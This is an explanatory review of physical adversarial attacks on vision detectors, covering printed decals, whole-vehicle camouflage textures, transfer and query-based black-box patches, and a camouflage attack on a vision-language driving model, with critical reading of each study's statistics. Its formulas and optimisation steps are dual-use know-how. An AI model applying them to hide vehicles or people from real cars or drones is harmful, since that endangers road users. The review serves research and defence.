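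The researchers tested the choice of inks separately. At level 4, they compared the colours their printer had produced with the evenly spaced colours that such studies commonly assume. Each figure for an optimised decal is the average of three training runs. The plain decal is the cargo marking without optimisation.

| Detector | Plain decal | Evenly spaced colours | Measured inks |
|---|---|---|---|
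| RetinaNet | 3.4% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| FCOS | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

On detectors, the optimised pattern added less than 3 percentage points to the effect of any decal that size. The measured inks weakened it slightly more, although the difference is clear only for FCOS and YOLOv8n.

The effect on segmentation was larger and less predictable. Measured inks raised the success rate on SegFormer-B0 from 10.6% to 14.7%, but lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% on CLIPSeg, which segments whatever a text prompt names. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the duller palette had steered the optimiser towards coarse patterns that survive the camera, but tests of eleven more palettes on SegFormer-B0 did not support this. Neither the number of inks nor greater colourfulness explained the results. Three palettes with random hues but similar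 lightness and colourfulness had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%, so the particular colours seem to matter, though nobody has explained why.

Finally, they printed the decal and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it. A small model close to the camera covers as many pixels as a real vehicle far away, so the photographs corresponded to heights of about 12 to 49 metres. RetinaNet found the vehicle both with and without the decal in all 21 pairs within the simulated range of heights.

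From zero successes in 21 trials, Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3% as the upper bound on the true rate with 95% confidence. If the rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133. They note that this bound doesn't exclude their simulated rate of 12.1%. That simulated rate is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which no detector exceeded 11% at any viewing angle.

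The bound is also too tight because it treats the 21 pairs as independent, when they came from only seven camera positions under different lighting. Counting each position once gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or 35%. A printed decal that matched the simulated one's 5.1% success rate on RetinaNet would still fail on all 21 pairs in a third of such tests. The only success came at the closest distance, which was outside the simulated range. There, the detector's score for the vehicle fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take around a hundred pairs.

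## Camouflage that covers a whole vehicle

A flat patch works only from directions where the camera can see it, and Xu and colleagues' T-shirt lost much of its effect when seen at an angle. Cameras may see a car from any side, so since 2019 researchers have computed patterns that cover its entire painted surface. The attacker can't repaint the car between frames, so a single design has to work from every side and at every distance.

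### The texture problem

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, set out the problem in roughly this form:

T* = argmin over T of E_φ[ L( F( S ⊙ R(M, T; φ) + (1 − S) ⊙ B ) ) ]

- M is the mesh, the car's shape built from many small flat triangles. It stays fixed.
- T is the texture, a flat image that holds the colour of every point on the car's surface, as if someone had peeled off the paint and spread it out. Each point on the mesh has a pair of coordinates, known as UV coordinates, that give its place in this image.
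- φ is the camera position: its distance, its elevation above the car and its direction around the car.
- R is the renderer, the software that draws the car as it looks from φ.
- B is a background image, and S is a mask that equals 1 where the car is and 0 elsewhere. The backgrounds usually come from CARLA, a driving simulator.
- F is the detector, and L is a loss that is low when the detector misses the car.
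- E_φ is the average over camera positions, which makes this a case of expectation over transformation with a solid car in place of a flat print.

The renderer finds the point of the car that each pixel shows and looks up that point's colour in T. If a pixel falls between two texture points, it may take 70% of its colour from one and 30% from the other. When the detector's gradient shows that darkening this pixel would lower the score, the optimiser applies 70% of the correction to the first point and 30% to the second. A renderer that allows this backward calculation is called differentiable.

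Edges are harder to handle because an ordinary renderer switches abruptly between surfaces at the outline of the car, or where one part hides another, and the jump has no usable gradient. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the jump with a gradual blend in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*.

Each rendered view provides gradients only for the visible part of the car, but the smoothness penalty (total variation) applies to the whole texture. When the view shows the front, the penalty therefore smooths out the pattern on the back. Liu and colleagues prevent this by freezing every point that the current camera can't see. Without this step, their success rates in simulation fell by 9 to 10 percentage points.

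### From a learned stand-in to simulated weather

The first of these methods, CAMOU (2019), had no differentiable renderer, so it could test a pattern on a simulated car but couldn't compute how to improve it. According to Yan and Yin, CAMOU trained a neural network to imitate the simulator and detector together and predict the detection score for a given camouflage. It then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, alternating between improving the network and improving the pattern. Such a search can end up exploiting the network's errors. A 2020 method used no such network and searched for patterns directly in the CARLA simulator with a genetic algorithm.

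Later methods used differentiable renderers and tried to make the simulated car more realistic. FCA (2022) optimised a texture for the full body so that the attack could still work when the car was partly hidden or far from the camera. Its renderer did not reproduce the effects of the surroundings, such as shadows. DTA (2022) added these with a network trained to reproduce how a scene changes an object's colours. ACTIVE (2023) projected a flat pattern onto the car along three axes, which made the pattern easier to use on different vehicles, and brought its colours closer to the background. RAUCA (2024) extracted the weather and lighting from each simulated scene and applied them to the rendered car.

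Liang and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated Audi E-Tron. The table shows YOLOv3's AP for the car at two camera elevations and averaged over eight elevations from 0 to 60 degrees.

| Camouflage | Level with the car | 30° above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.57 | 96.24 | 90.17 |
| FCA | 93.37 | 39.78 | 52.56 |
| DTA | 76.80 | 56.91 | 54.49 |
| ACTIVE | 65.19 | 19.34 | 32.18 |
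| RAUCA | 38.67 | 13.81 | 13.19 |
| Gradient calibration (2025) | 12.53 | 0 | 2.16 |

The averages make all the attacks look more effective than they would be on a road. With the camera 60 degrees above the car, YOLOv3's AP was only 45.30 on the ordinary car, and FCA and the later methods all brought it close to zero. At the car's own level, which is closer to what a following car's camera sees, FCA had almost no effect. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which stay uncovered and give the detector a strong cue. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, most earlier camouflages also did worst when the camera was low and faced the side of the car.

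The comparison may also be a little unfair to the older methods. Liang and colleagues converted every texture to a common format and confined it to the same areas of the vehicle's body, which probably changed some of the designs.

### When camera positions disagree

Suppose that brightening one point on a car's door by 0.4 would help hide the car from the front, but hiding it from the side requires darkening the same point by 0.3. The average change is (0.4 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.05, which brightens the point only slightly. The car becomes slightly harder to detect from the front and slightly easier to detect from the side.

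Liang and colleagues call their remedy gradient decorrelation. They sort the camera positions by loss, with the one where the attack is doing worst first, and leave its gradient g₁ unchanged. From the next gradient, g₂, they subtract whatever lies along g₁:

g₂′ = g₂ − [ (g₂ · g₁) / (g₁ · g₁) ] g₁

They do the same with each later gradient, subtracting its components along all the earlier ones, and then average the results. If the front view comes first in the example, the factor in brackets is (−0.3 × 0.4) / 0.4² = −0.75, so g₂′ = −0.3 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0. The average is now (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2, four times the original change. If the side view comes first, the point gets darker by 0.15.

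The outweighed view still affects the rest of the texture. The table below includes a second point that is visible only from the side. Brightening it by 0.2 would help in that view.

| | Point on the door | Point seen only from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Front view | +0.4 | 0 |
| Side view | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Plain average | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| After decorrelation | +0.20 | +0.10 |

The subtraction removes agreement as well as conflict. If the side view also required a brighter door, by 0.3, the plain average would be 0.35, but decorrelation would again give 0.2. Liang and colleagues intend this, because many similar views in a batch would otherwise make the steps too large. The formula also compares whole gradients instead of single points, so two views can still cancel out on the door if they agree enough elsewhere.

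Gradient calibration, which gives the method its name, copies the gradient at each sampled texture point to the unsampled points within a set radius. Without calibration, only the sampled points receive a gradient, and these are sparse when the car is distant and covers few pixels. If the renderer samples the second, fifth and eighth points in a row of nine, the update changes only those three, and the changes look like isolated specks in a close-up. With calibration and a radius of one point, all nine change. If the radius is too large, the changes spread to parts of the car they weren't computed for, and the attack gets weaker.

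Calibration strengthened the attack more than decorrelation did. Without either, YOLOv3's average AP under attack was 11.75. Decorrelation alone lowered it to 8.63, calibration alone to 3.45 and both together to 2.16. On Faster R-CNN, which the optimisation did not use, AP fell from 40.95 to 31.63 with decorrelation, 18.33 with calibration and 14.57 with both.

Gradients can also conflict when an attacker optimises one texture against several detectors. TACO, an earlier camouflage method, used several YOLO models at once. Liu and colleagues say its developers chose these models by intuition and that the camouflage transferred poorly. When Liu's team gave TACO a set of very different detectors instead, it still transferred worse than a method that used only one detector. They attribute this to the gradients cancelling out.

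One method divides the texture into small squares and resolves conflicts between detectors in each square separately, because the changes needed to fool two detectors may be compatible on the roof but conflict on a door. An attack succeeds if the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%. With squares of 16 × 16 points, the success rate on the four detectors used in the optimisation was 76.81%, compared with 62.90% when the texture was treated as a whole.

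### Cars reconstructed from photographs

All of these methods depend on a simulated car that only approximates a real one. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, instead reconstruct the target from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents an object as a large number of soft, coloured blobs, each with the shape

g(x) = exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where x is a point in space, μ is the centre of the blob and Σ sets its size, proportions and orientation. The value is 1 at the centre and fades smoothly outwards. To draw the car, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them according to their opacity. It adjusts them until the drawings match the photographs. The whole process is differentiable and fast enough to repeat thousands of times.

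In the standard version, each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which is how the technique reproduces reflections. An attacker's optimiser can therefore give the car one pattern when seen from the left and another from the right, which ordinary paint cannot do. An earlier version of Lou and colleagues' attack had this problem. They now store the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, its metallic shine and the light falling on it, and let the optimiser change only the colour. This also lets them relight the car during training, while a second model adjusts the background to match.

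They also changed how training selects camera positions and lighting. Plain averaging can leave a few conditions in which the attack always fails. Lou and colleagues keep a difficulty score sᵢ for each combination of camera position and lighting, and after every trial they set it to the average of its old value and the latest loss. They choose the next combination i with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

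with τ set to 1. A combination with a score of 0.9 then comes up about 2.2 times as often as one with a score of 0.1. All scores start at 10, so early training favours combinations it hasn't tried yet. According to Lou and colleagues, this is equivalent to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss. That would be exact if the scores were the current losses, but they are running averages, so the equivalence is only approximate.

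The camouflage was computed on YOLOv3 and tested on six detectors with 4,320 simulated images. It lowered average AP from 61.26 to 6.77, while the best earlier method, RAUCA-E2E, a 2025 extension of RAUCA, lowered it to 13.33. Removing the difficulty scores raised the new method's AP to 9.68, and removing the separation of colour from light raised it to 12.61, so the more realistic lighting contributed more.

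The camouflage was much less effective against two larger, more recent detectors. AP fell from 93.87 to 67.49 on GLIP and from 89.93 to 74.21 on DINO, so both still found the car in most conditions.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Gradient calibration reduced YOLOv3's AP from 90.17 on the uncamouflaged car to 2.16 in Liang and colleagues' tests, and from 52.51 to 12.07 in the newer tests, which covered camera elevations up to 90 degrees and more kinds of weather.

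### Fooling the detector without attracting attention

Most of these textures are conspicuous, like the patterns on clothing, but some methods are designed to be less so. DAS (2021) was meant to draw less attention from both detectors and people, but in Liang and colleagues' comparison it lowered YOLOv3's average AP only from 90.17 to 86.81. ACTIVE, which also adapts its colours to the background, did better than both FCA and DTA. A more ordinary look therefore doesn't always make an attack weaker, although ACTIVE differs from FCA and DTA in other ways too.

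Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, use an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a real photograph, without a mesh or renderer. One version imitates the vehicle's immediate surroundings. The other imitates something typical of the scene, so that a boat on a lake looks like water and a car in a car park looks like trees.

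The generator learns in two stages. In the first, it learns to copy the reference style while keeping the vehicle's pattern of light and dark, which preserves its visible shape. The second stage adds one loss that trains the generator to make the detector classify the vehicle as background, and another that keeps the colours close to those from the first stage. Comparing the two stages shows how much of the drop in detection comes from ordinary blending and how much from the adversarial training. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5 for the version that imitates the surroundings, on everyday photographs from COCO and aerial images from LINZ, a New Zealand dataset.

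| Photographs and detector | Original | Blending only | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 85.2 | 13.7 |

Blending alone left most vehicles detectable. Adversarial training caused most of the drop in detection, but it also pulled the camouflage away from the chosen style. When Fang and colleagues removed the loss that constrained the colours, the generator shifted them to lower the detector's confidence. The attacker therefore has to decide how to weight looking ordinary against fooling the detector.

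Fang and colleagues also showed people a photograph with a box around the vehicle, along with three edited versions, and asked which version best matched the surroundings or the reference object. Participants preferred the new method 53.1% of the time for the version based on the surroundings and 85.3% for the version based on the scene. In another study, participants chose the most natural of three edits, but the alternatives were weakened variants of the same method. Neither study measured whether people would overlook the vehicle, since participants knew where it was and the best of three edits could still be conspicuous. A more useful test would show people unmarked pictures and measure how often and how quickly they find the vehicle.

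The method also solves an easier problem than camouflaging a whole vehicle, because each edit only has to work in one photograph and doesn't provide a texture for the far side of the car. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle that imitates its immediate surroundings would need repainting whenever it moved. Their scene-based version is meant to avoid that. When they pasted camouflaged vehicles into new backgrounds of the same type, Faster R-CNN's AP was 38.2, against 99.5 for the same vehicles without camouflage.

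The physical test used a projector to cast the edited images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room. The detector missed the vehicle in all 15 images, but this depended on high confidence thresholds of 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. Some vehicles still had confidences of around 0.5 to 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5 the detector would have reported at least some of them. Because the projector was aligned with the camera, the pattern also didn't have to work from several sides.

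### From scale models to full-size cars

Covering a real car is expensive, so most physical tests use scale models. Lou and colleagues printed several camouflages as stickers for a 1:24 toy Audi and took about 1,200 photographs of each. The table compares YOLOv3's AP in simulation and on the toy. The averages for the toy also include tests in strong light.

| Camouflage | Simulation | Toy, normal light | Toy, low light | Toy, average |
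|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.51 | 91.34 | 91.69 | 91.31 |
| DTA | 34.62 | 80.35 | 90.74 | 83.27 |
| ACTIVE | 19.34 | 24.25 | 39.58 | 32.83 |
| Gradient calibration | 12.07 | 23.45 | 81.51 | 56.17 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.21 | 22.12 | 45.34 | 34.52 |
| R-PGA | 2.27 | 18.49 | 36.37 | 28.40 |

R-PGA did best both in simulation and on the toy vehicle, but its advantage was much smaller on the toy. It cut the detector's average precision (AP) by 96% in simulation and by 69% on the toy. Lou and colleagues name RAUCA-E2E as the closest competitor, 6.12 points behind, but in their own figures ACTIVE was closer, 4.43 points behind.

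Gradient calibration was clearly stronger than ACTIVE in simulation but much weaker on the toy. Lighting explains most of the reversal, because the two performed almost equally in normal light, while the calibrated texture had little effect in low light. A faulty reproduction probably isn't the cause, since three of R-PGA's authors, including the first author of the calibration paper, had worked on both methods. A better score in CARLA is therefore weak evidence that a camouflage will work better once printed.

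Liu and colleagues found a smaller drop in success rate with a 1:18 scale model. Their success rates were between 65.71% and 72.76%, about 10 percentage points below those in simulation. They covered the model with a matte film, which would have reduced reflections.

Scale models test whether the printed colours survive a real lens and sensor. YOLOv3 also had no trouble recognising the plain toy as a car, with an AP of 91.31. At 1:24, distances of 20 to 50 centimetres correspond to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car, so the results don't cover longer ranges. Lou and colleagues photographed the toy only from elevations of 30 and 60 degrees, which leaves out the low views that are hardest for the attacker. A toy indoors also doesn't reproduce haze, road dirt or street reflections in large curved panels.

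In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a full-size Audi with printed camouflage to test an attack on systems that combine several cameras. They recorded 150 samples of the car in each of three finishes: ordinary paint, an older camouflage and their own. On average, the models missed the car with the new camouflage in 51.18% of the samples in which they had detected it with ordinary paint. This is a substantial effect on a real vehicle, given that the attacker had no access to these models. However, none of the three finishes was a random pattern, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect any unusual paintwork would have had.

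The full-size result also averages separate samples, while a camera on the road usually sees a car continuously from changing positions. *ALLUDE* (2026) examines this difference in simulation, using textures from CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA and a new one optimised against DETR. The new texture reduced mAP to 0.00 in all nine weather conditions, but none of the textures kept the car hidden across the views when the camera moved.

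## Attacking a detector that cannot be inspected

Researchers with access to the target model's weights made most of the patches and textures described so far. Someone attacking a real vehicle or drone usually lacks that access because the manufacturer keeps the model private. The attacker can instead compute the pattern on a surrogate model and hope it transfers to the target, or query the target and learn from its outputs.

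### Why a pattern can work on another model

A change that lowers the surrogate's loss also lowers the target's loss if the two gradients mostly agree. One step of the iterative attack, computed on the surrogate, changes the target's loss by roughly

−α · Σₚ gₜ(p) · sign(gₛ(p))

where p runs over the pattern's colour values, gₛ and gₜ are the gradients of the surrogate and the target, and α is the step size. Every value on which the two signs agree helps the attacker, and every value on which they differ works against the attack.

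Detectors often agree because they rely on similar cues. They learn these cues because their developers train them on the same photographs to find the same classes, and often reuse the same feature extractors. Each model also has its own quirks, and an attack optimised against only one surrogate exploits those too.

An ensemble of surrogates reduces this problem because averaging their gradients cancels some of the quirks of individual surrogates. In the invented example below, each surrogate disagrees with the target on one of three values.

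| Gradient | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Fall in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | +3 | −1 | +3 | 2α |
| Surrogate B | +3 | +3 | −1 | 2α |
| Average of A and B | +3 | +1 | +1 | 4α |
| Target | +2 | +1 | +1 | |

The average has the right sign everywhere, so a step based on it works twice as well as a step based on either surrogate alone. But averaging would not remove a quirk that A and B shared, so the surrogates should differ. If they differ too much, their useful gradients can also cancel out. This seems to have happened when later researchers recomputed the TACO camouflage on a very mixed set of detectors.

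Random transformations have a similar effect. A pattern that depends on exactly how one model's grid lines up with the image stops working when the optimiser shifts or resizes it, so training tends to produce patterns without that dependence. T-SEA, a 2023 method, also varies the surrogate by randomly disturbing its layers, which makes one model behave like several slightly different ones. It also blanks out parts of the patch so that the attack doesn't depend on a few pixels.

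An attacker can also target the detector's intermediate features rather than its final scores. Detector families represent "nothing here" differently, but many compute their feature maps with similar networks, so a pattern that scrambles those maps should disrupt the detector's later steps. In the driving study discussed at the end of this section, however, such an attack worked mainly when the attacker knew the model.

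### Two surrogates and one unseen detector

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch called AdvAD on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They pasted it onto the objects in COCO photographs and measured mAP on those two detectors and on SSD, which they had not used to optimise the patch. They don't report mAP without a patch, so the plain patches in their table are the only baseline.

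| Patch | Computed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 60.10 | 52.53 | 56.19 |
| Plain white | – | 53.75 | 45.61 | 52.07 |
| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.22 | 34.41 | 40.06 |
| Thys and colleagues' method | YOLOv5 | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |

The fair test is on SSD, where the AdvAD patch lowered mAP by 20 points more than a white patch did, compared with 15 points more for the 2019 method with a single surrogate. On a second set of photographs, PASCAL VOC, AdvAD's lead over the 2019 method on SSD was only 2.5 points.

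Zhu and colleagues also left each detector out of the optimisation in turn. Faster R-CNN scored 33.87 when the optimiser had not used it and 29.40 when it had used all three detectors. The corresponding scores were 28.15 and 22.91 for YOLOv5, and 32.08 and 30.65 for SSD. The detectors therefore scored 1.4 to 5.2 points higher when the attacker had no access to them, a small difference compared with the effect of the patch.

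The gain probably comes from the second surrogate rather than from the paper's other additions. AdvAD adjusts each surrogate's weight during training by subtracting an amount proportional to its loss. Suppose two surrogates both have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.8 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. The new weights are 0.42 and 0.48, or 0.47 and 0.53 after rescaling. The optimiser then gives less weight to the detector that the patch fools least, which seems backwards for a patch meant to fool every model. The adjustment had little effect, since removing it raised mAP by at most 0.4 points. Removing the classification loss even made the patch slightly stronger on SSD, lowering mAP to 30.29.

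These measurements come from everyday photographs, despite the paper's title. Zhu and colleagues also put patches on simulated trucks and printed some for real scenes, but they show only example images from those tests and report no success rates.

### Transfer within and across families

Cao and colleagues provide better evidence on driving images. They computed each patch on one surrogate, using only low-resolution photographs of pedestrians, and tested it on eight other datasets, seven of them from driving. To prepare the patch for distant pedestrians, they made people smaller relative to the frame by padding half of the training images to 1,920 pixels square. Their loss multiplies a box's confidence by its overlap with the largest person in the image, so the optimiser can't succeed just by breaking one box into fragments.

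Each detector's output on unaltered images counts as correct, so mAP without a patch is 100 by definition. The third column below averages the results for patches computed on the seven other models.

| Target | Random patch | Patches from other models | Patch from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 81.7 | 32.0 | 12.8 |
| YOLOv3 | 87.6 | 31.7 | 22.3 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 81.5 | 25.9 | 3.2 |
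| YOLOv4 | 86.8 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 80.3 | 38.1 | 32.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 83.2 | 56.9 | 54.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 82.5 | 42.0 | 34.7 |
| SSD | 84.0 | 46.1 | 51.1 |

Patches computed on one YOLO model worked no better on other YOLO models than patches computed on Faster R-CNN or SSD. They lowered the six YOLO targets to an average mAP of 41.5, compared with 40.8 for the patches from Faster R-CNN and SSD. On the strict test, which requires a person to go entirely undetected, the patches from outside the YOLO family did better, with 58% against 51%. The YOLO name covers models by different developers with different feature extractors, so it may be a poor guide to how similar two models are.

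The choice of target model mattered more than the choice of surrogate. YOLOv4 kept an mAP of at least 55 whichever surrogate the attacker used, even when it was YOLOv4 itself. YOLOv3-tiny, a smaller model for weak hardware, never scored above 34.

The patches also lowered the scores of newer models. Averaged over all eight surrogates, they left YOLOv8 at 60.2, YOLO11 at 50.2 and the transformer RT-DETRv2 at 50.0. The patch from YOLOv2, a much older model, brought RT-DETRv2 down to 29.85. Cao and colleagues give no random-patch results for these three models, so part of the drop may come from the patch covering the person.

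Transfer to new images can be harder than transfer to new models. Cao and colleagues tested the 2019 person patch on the same datasets. YOLOv2, the model the patch was designed to fool, still scored 76.3, compared with 81.7 with a random patch.

They also printed their own patch on a sheet of A4 paper. A pedestrian held it while a car with a smartphone inside approached at about 7 km/h. YOLOv4-tiny missed the pedestrian for 2.3 consecutive seconds, starting when the car was less than 4 metres away. Three earlier patches hid the pedestrian for between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9. The paper doesn't name the surrogate for this test, so the result is weak evidence of transfer.

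Making an unseen detector report a particular wrong label is harder than hiding an object from it. For example, Shapira and colleagues' patch for making detectors report a bus rarely worked on YOLOv3 until they trained the patch on three YOLO versions together.

### Learning from the detector's answers

An attacker who can run the detector but not look inside it can estimate the gradient by trial and error. They add a small random variation to the patch, record the detector's new confidence, and repeat with other variations. Suppose the current confidence is 0.80 and four variations give 0.78, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.75. The attacker moves the patch towards the fourth variation, slightly towards the first, and away from the second. The third has no effect on the move because it left the confidence unchanged. Each variation changes all the pixels at once, so the attacker learns little about any one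 pixel from a single run, but the average over many runs approximates the direction of the gradient.

PatchBandit, the black-box method of MohajerAnsari and colleagues, combines this estimate with a search for a good place to put the patch. It predicts how promising each position is from simple features, such as whether a patch there would overlap an object, and updates the prediction after every trial. The patch starts small and grows only when the attack stops improving.

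They take the class with the highest confidence in the clean image and count the attack as a success if the patch lowers that class's highest score anywhere in the image by at least 0.25 and to 0.10 or less. The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Detector | Success | Success with a fixed 160-pixel patch | Median patch area |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 71.1% | 8.32% of the image |
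| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 79.6% | 0.92% |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 55.4% | 8.32% |

The threshold of 0.10 is strict, since many systems discard detections well above it. But an attack counts as a success whatever the detector reports instead, so the boat reported as a cat counts. The patch may also cover part of the object, and the paper has no comparison with a plain patch in the same place. The learned placement contributed little to the success rates, which were 78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3% without it, although attacking Faster R-CNN then took twice as many queries.

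The query budget is unclear because MohajerAnsari and colleagues state no numerical limit and give two sets of medians for the same attack. One table gives 1,079 queries for YOLOv5, 177 for Faster R-CNN and 290 for YOLOS, while another gives 49, 8 and 290. The 49 and 8 are probably counts of rounds, with 22 queries per round and one more for the clean image, because 49 × 22 + 1 = 1,079 and 8 × 22 + 1 = 177. If the 290 for YOLOS also counts rounds, that attack needed about 6,400 queries.

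The paper's main efficiency claim is that PatchBandit needs over a thousand times fewer queries than an earlier method, based on 49 queries compared with about 110,000. With 1,079 queries instead of 49, the factor is about 100. The earlier method also produced one patch for many images, while PatchBandit has to start again for each image.

A deployed vehicle or weapon seldom allows such an attack, which needs the confidence score for the same scene hundreds of times, each time with a slightly different patch. A car's detector passes its scores to other software and shows the driver an icon at most. Even if an attacker could read the scores from outside and display the patch on a screen, 1,079 queries at 30 frames per second would take 36 seconds, during which nothing else in the scene could move. Someone who owned an identical car could experiment on it, but would still see only what the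 car displays or does. A military drone reports its detections to its own operators, if to anyone. Cao and colleagues add that repeated queries are costly and easily raise alarms. Attacks on commercial cars, which the next section covers, therefore depend mostly on transfer.

### Which detectors resist best

No detector family was the most resistant to attack in every test. Faster R-CNN was the easiest target for PatchBandit, yet Li and Shafto found it much harder than YOLOv3 to attack through a neighbouring object. YOLOS resisted PatchBandit best, but it is only one transformer, and the three models differ in much more than their family.

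*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* makes the widest comparison, using white-box attacks that change the whole image instead of a patch. Detectors with transformer feature extractors were only slightly more robust than those with convolutional ones, an older design that uses layers of local filters. Larger models did moderately better. Several transformer detectors resisted the attacks relatively well, but only with a large feature extractor, so the extractor's size and type may affect robustness more than how the detector predicts boxes.

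The results in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) look more encouraging. The paper tested RF-DETR, a recent transformer detector, on photographs of pedestrians with a patch made by Thys and colleagues' 2019 method. RF-DETR's feature extractor learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINO, which is unrelated to the DINO detector. Without a defence, RF-DETR kept an AP50 of 72.74%, while an ordinary Faster R-CNN fell from 96.21% to 36.99%. The paper's defence, which blurs suspicious regions, raised RF-DETR's AP50 to 89.24%.

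The result shows that a modern detector can withstand an old type of patch much better than a standard older model, apparently even when the attacker has its weights. The test does not measure transfer, because it gives the attacker full access. Zhang and colleagues also give no AP50 for RF-DETR on clean images, so we don't know how much the attack lowered it. If RF-DETR's clean AP50 was about the same as Faster R-CNN's, the attack lowered it by nearly a quarter.

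The 2019 method was also the weakest of the four physical attacks they ran on Faster R-CNN. The T-shirt attack lowered that model's score to 8.93%, and two patterns covering all of a person's clothing lowered it to 0.21% and 0.32%. They didn't try any of these three attacks on RF-DETR, so its score isn't evidence that it would recognise someone wearing one of these patterns.

### Models that combine vision and language

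The few measurements suggest that language-guided detectors, such as GLIP and Grounding DINO, are harder to fool than older ones, though still vulnerable. Lou and colleagues computed their camouflage on YOLOv3, and GLIP still found the camouflaged car in most conditions. GLIP with a large feature extractor was also among the better performers in the white-box benchmark. The benchmark's developers list MM Grounding DINO, a version of Grounding DINO, among the robust models too, but they report elsewhere that they lacked the computing power to attack it, so that ranking is unreliable.

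Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the scene and recommend what the car should do. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked one called Dolphins in the CARLA simulator by repainting another vehicle in its view. These models answer in free text, so there is no single class score to lower. The researchers instead targeted two earlier stages, the encoder, which extracts features from the image, and the projector, which converts those features into a form the language model can read.

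The loss compares the features of the repainted car with those of the ordinary one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The optimiser changes the texture to minimise this similarity. The loss doesn't involve the user's question, so the same texture should disrupt the answers to many questions.

| Texture | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
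|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FCA | 26% | 24% | 4% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% |
| Kong and colleagues | 78% | 56% | 28% |

The figures are success rates on questions about what the car should do, what will happen next and what is in the scene. The attack disrupted the recommended action far more often than the description of the scene, so checking only the description would miss many of the errors. Kong and colleagues don't say exactly when they counted an answer as wrong. Their formal condition requires only a different answer from the one given for the ordinary car, which a change of wording could satisfy. The 0% success rate for random textures suggests that they scored more strictly.

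It is also unclear whether Kong and colleagues recomputed the older FCA and RAUCA textures for Dolphins, the driving model. If they reused textures designed for ordinary detectors, the comparison partly measures the advantage of knowing the target. The older textures' success rates would then also be evidence that camouflage for detectors can transfer to a very different kind of model. All the tests took place in simulation at 5 and 10 metres, and doubling the distance cut one success rate from 78% to 56%. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their attack still works mainly when the attacker knows the model.

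## From a missed detection to a driving error

Most of the studies described so far examine only the detector's output. In most driving software, that output goes through several more steps before it affects the brakes. A tracker links detections from successive frames, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, a planner decides what the car should do, and a controller operates the brakes and steering. Any of these steps can remove an error, pass it on or make it worse. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers, gives an example of prediction making an error worse. A false object may be too far away to trigger braking, but the car brakes anyway if the prediction module calculates that the object will soon be in the car's path.

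### How a tracker absorbs errors

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual tracker design. The tracker keeps a record, called a track, of each object's position and speed. In every frame, it predicts where the tracked objects should be, matches the predictions to the new detections by their overlap (IoU), and corrects the tracks. It creates a track only after an object has been detected for H frames in a row, and deletes a track only after R frames without a match. For a camera running at 30 frames per second, the paper cites recommended settings of H = 6 and R = 60, or 0.2 and 2 seconds.

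To remove an object that already has a track, an attacker has to hide it for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that this requires a success rate of over 98%, but that threshold is too low. An attack that succeeded in each frame independently with a probability of 98.3% would hide the object for 60 frames in a row only 36% of the time.

An object without a track is easier to hide, because the attacker only has to prevent six detections in a row. A stop sign starts out without a track, since it is too small to detect when the car is far away.

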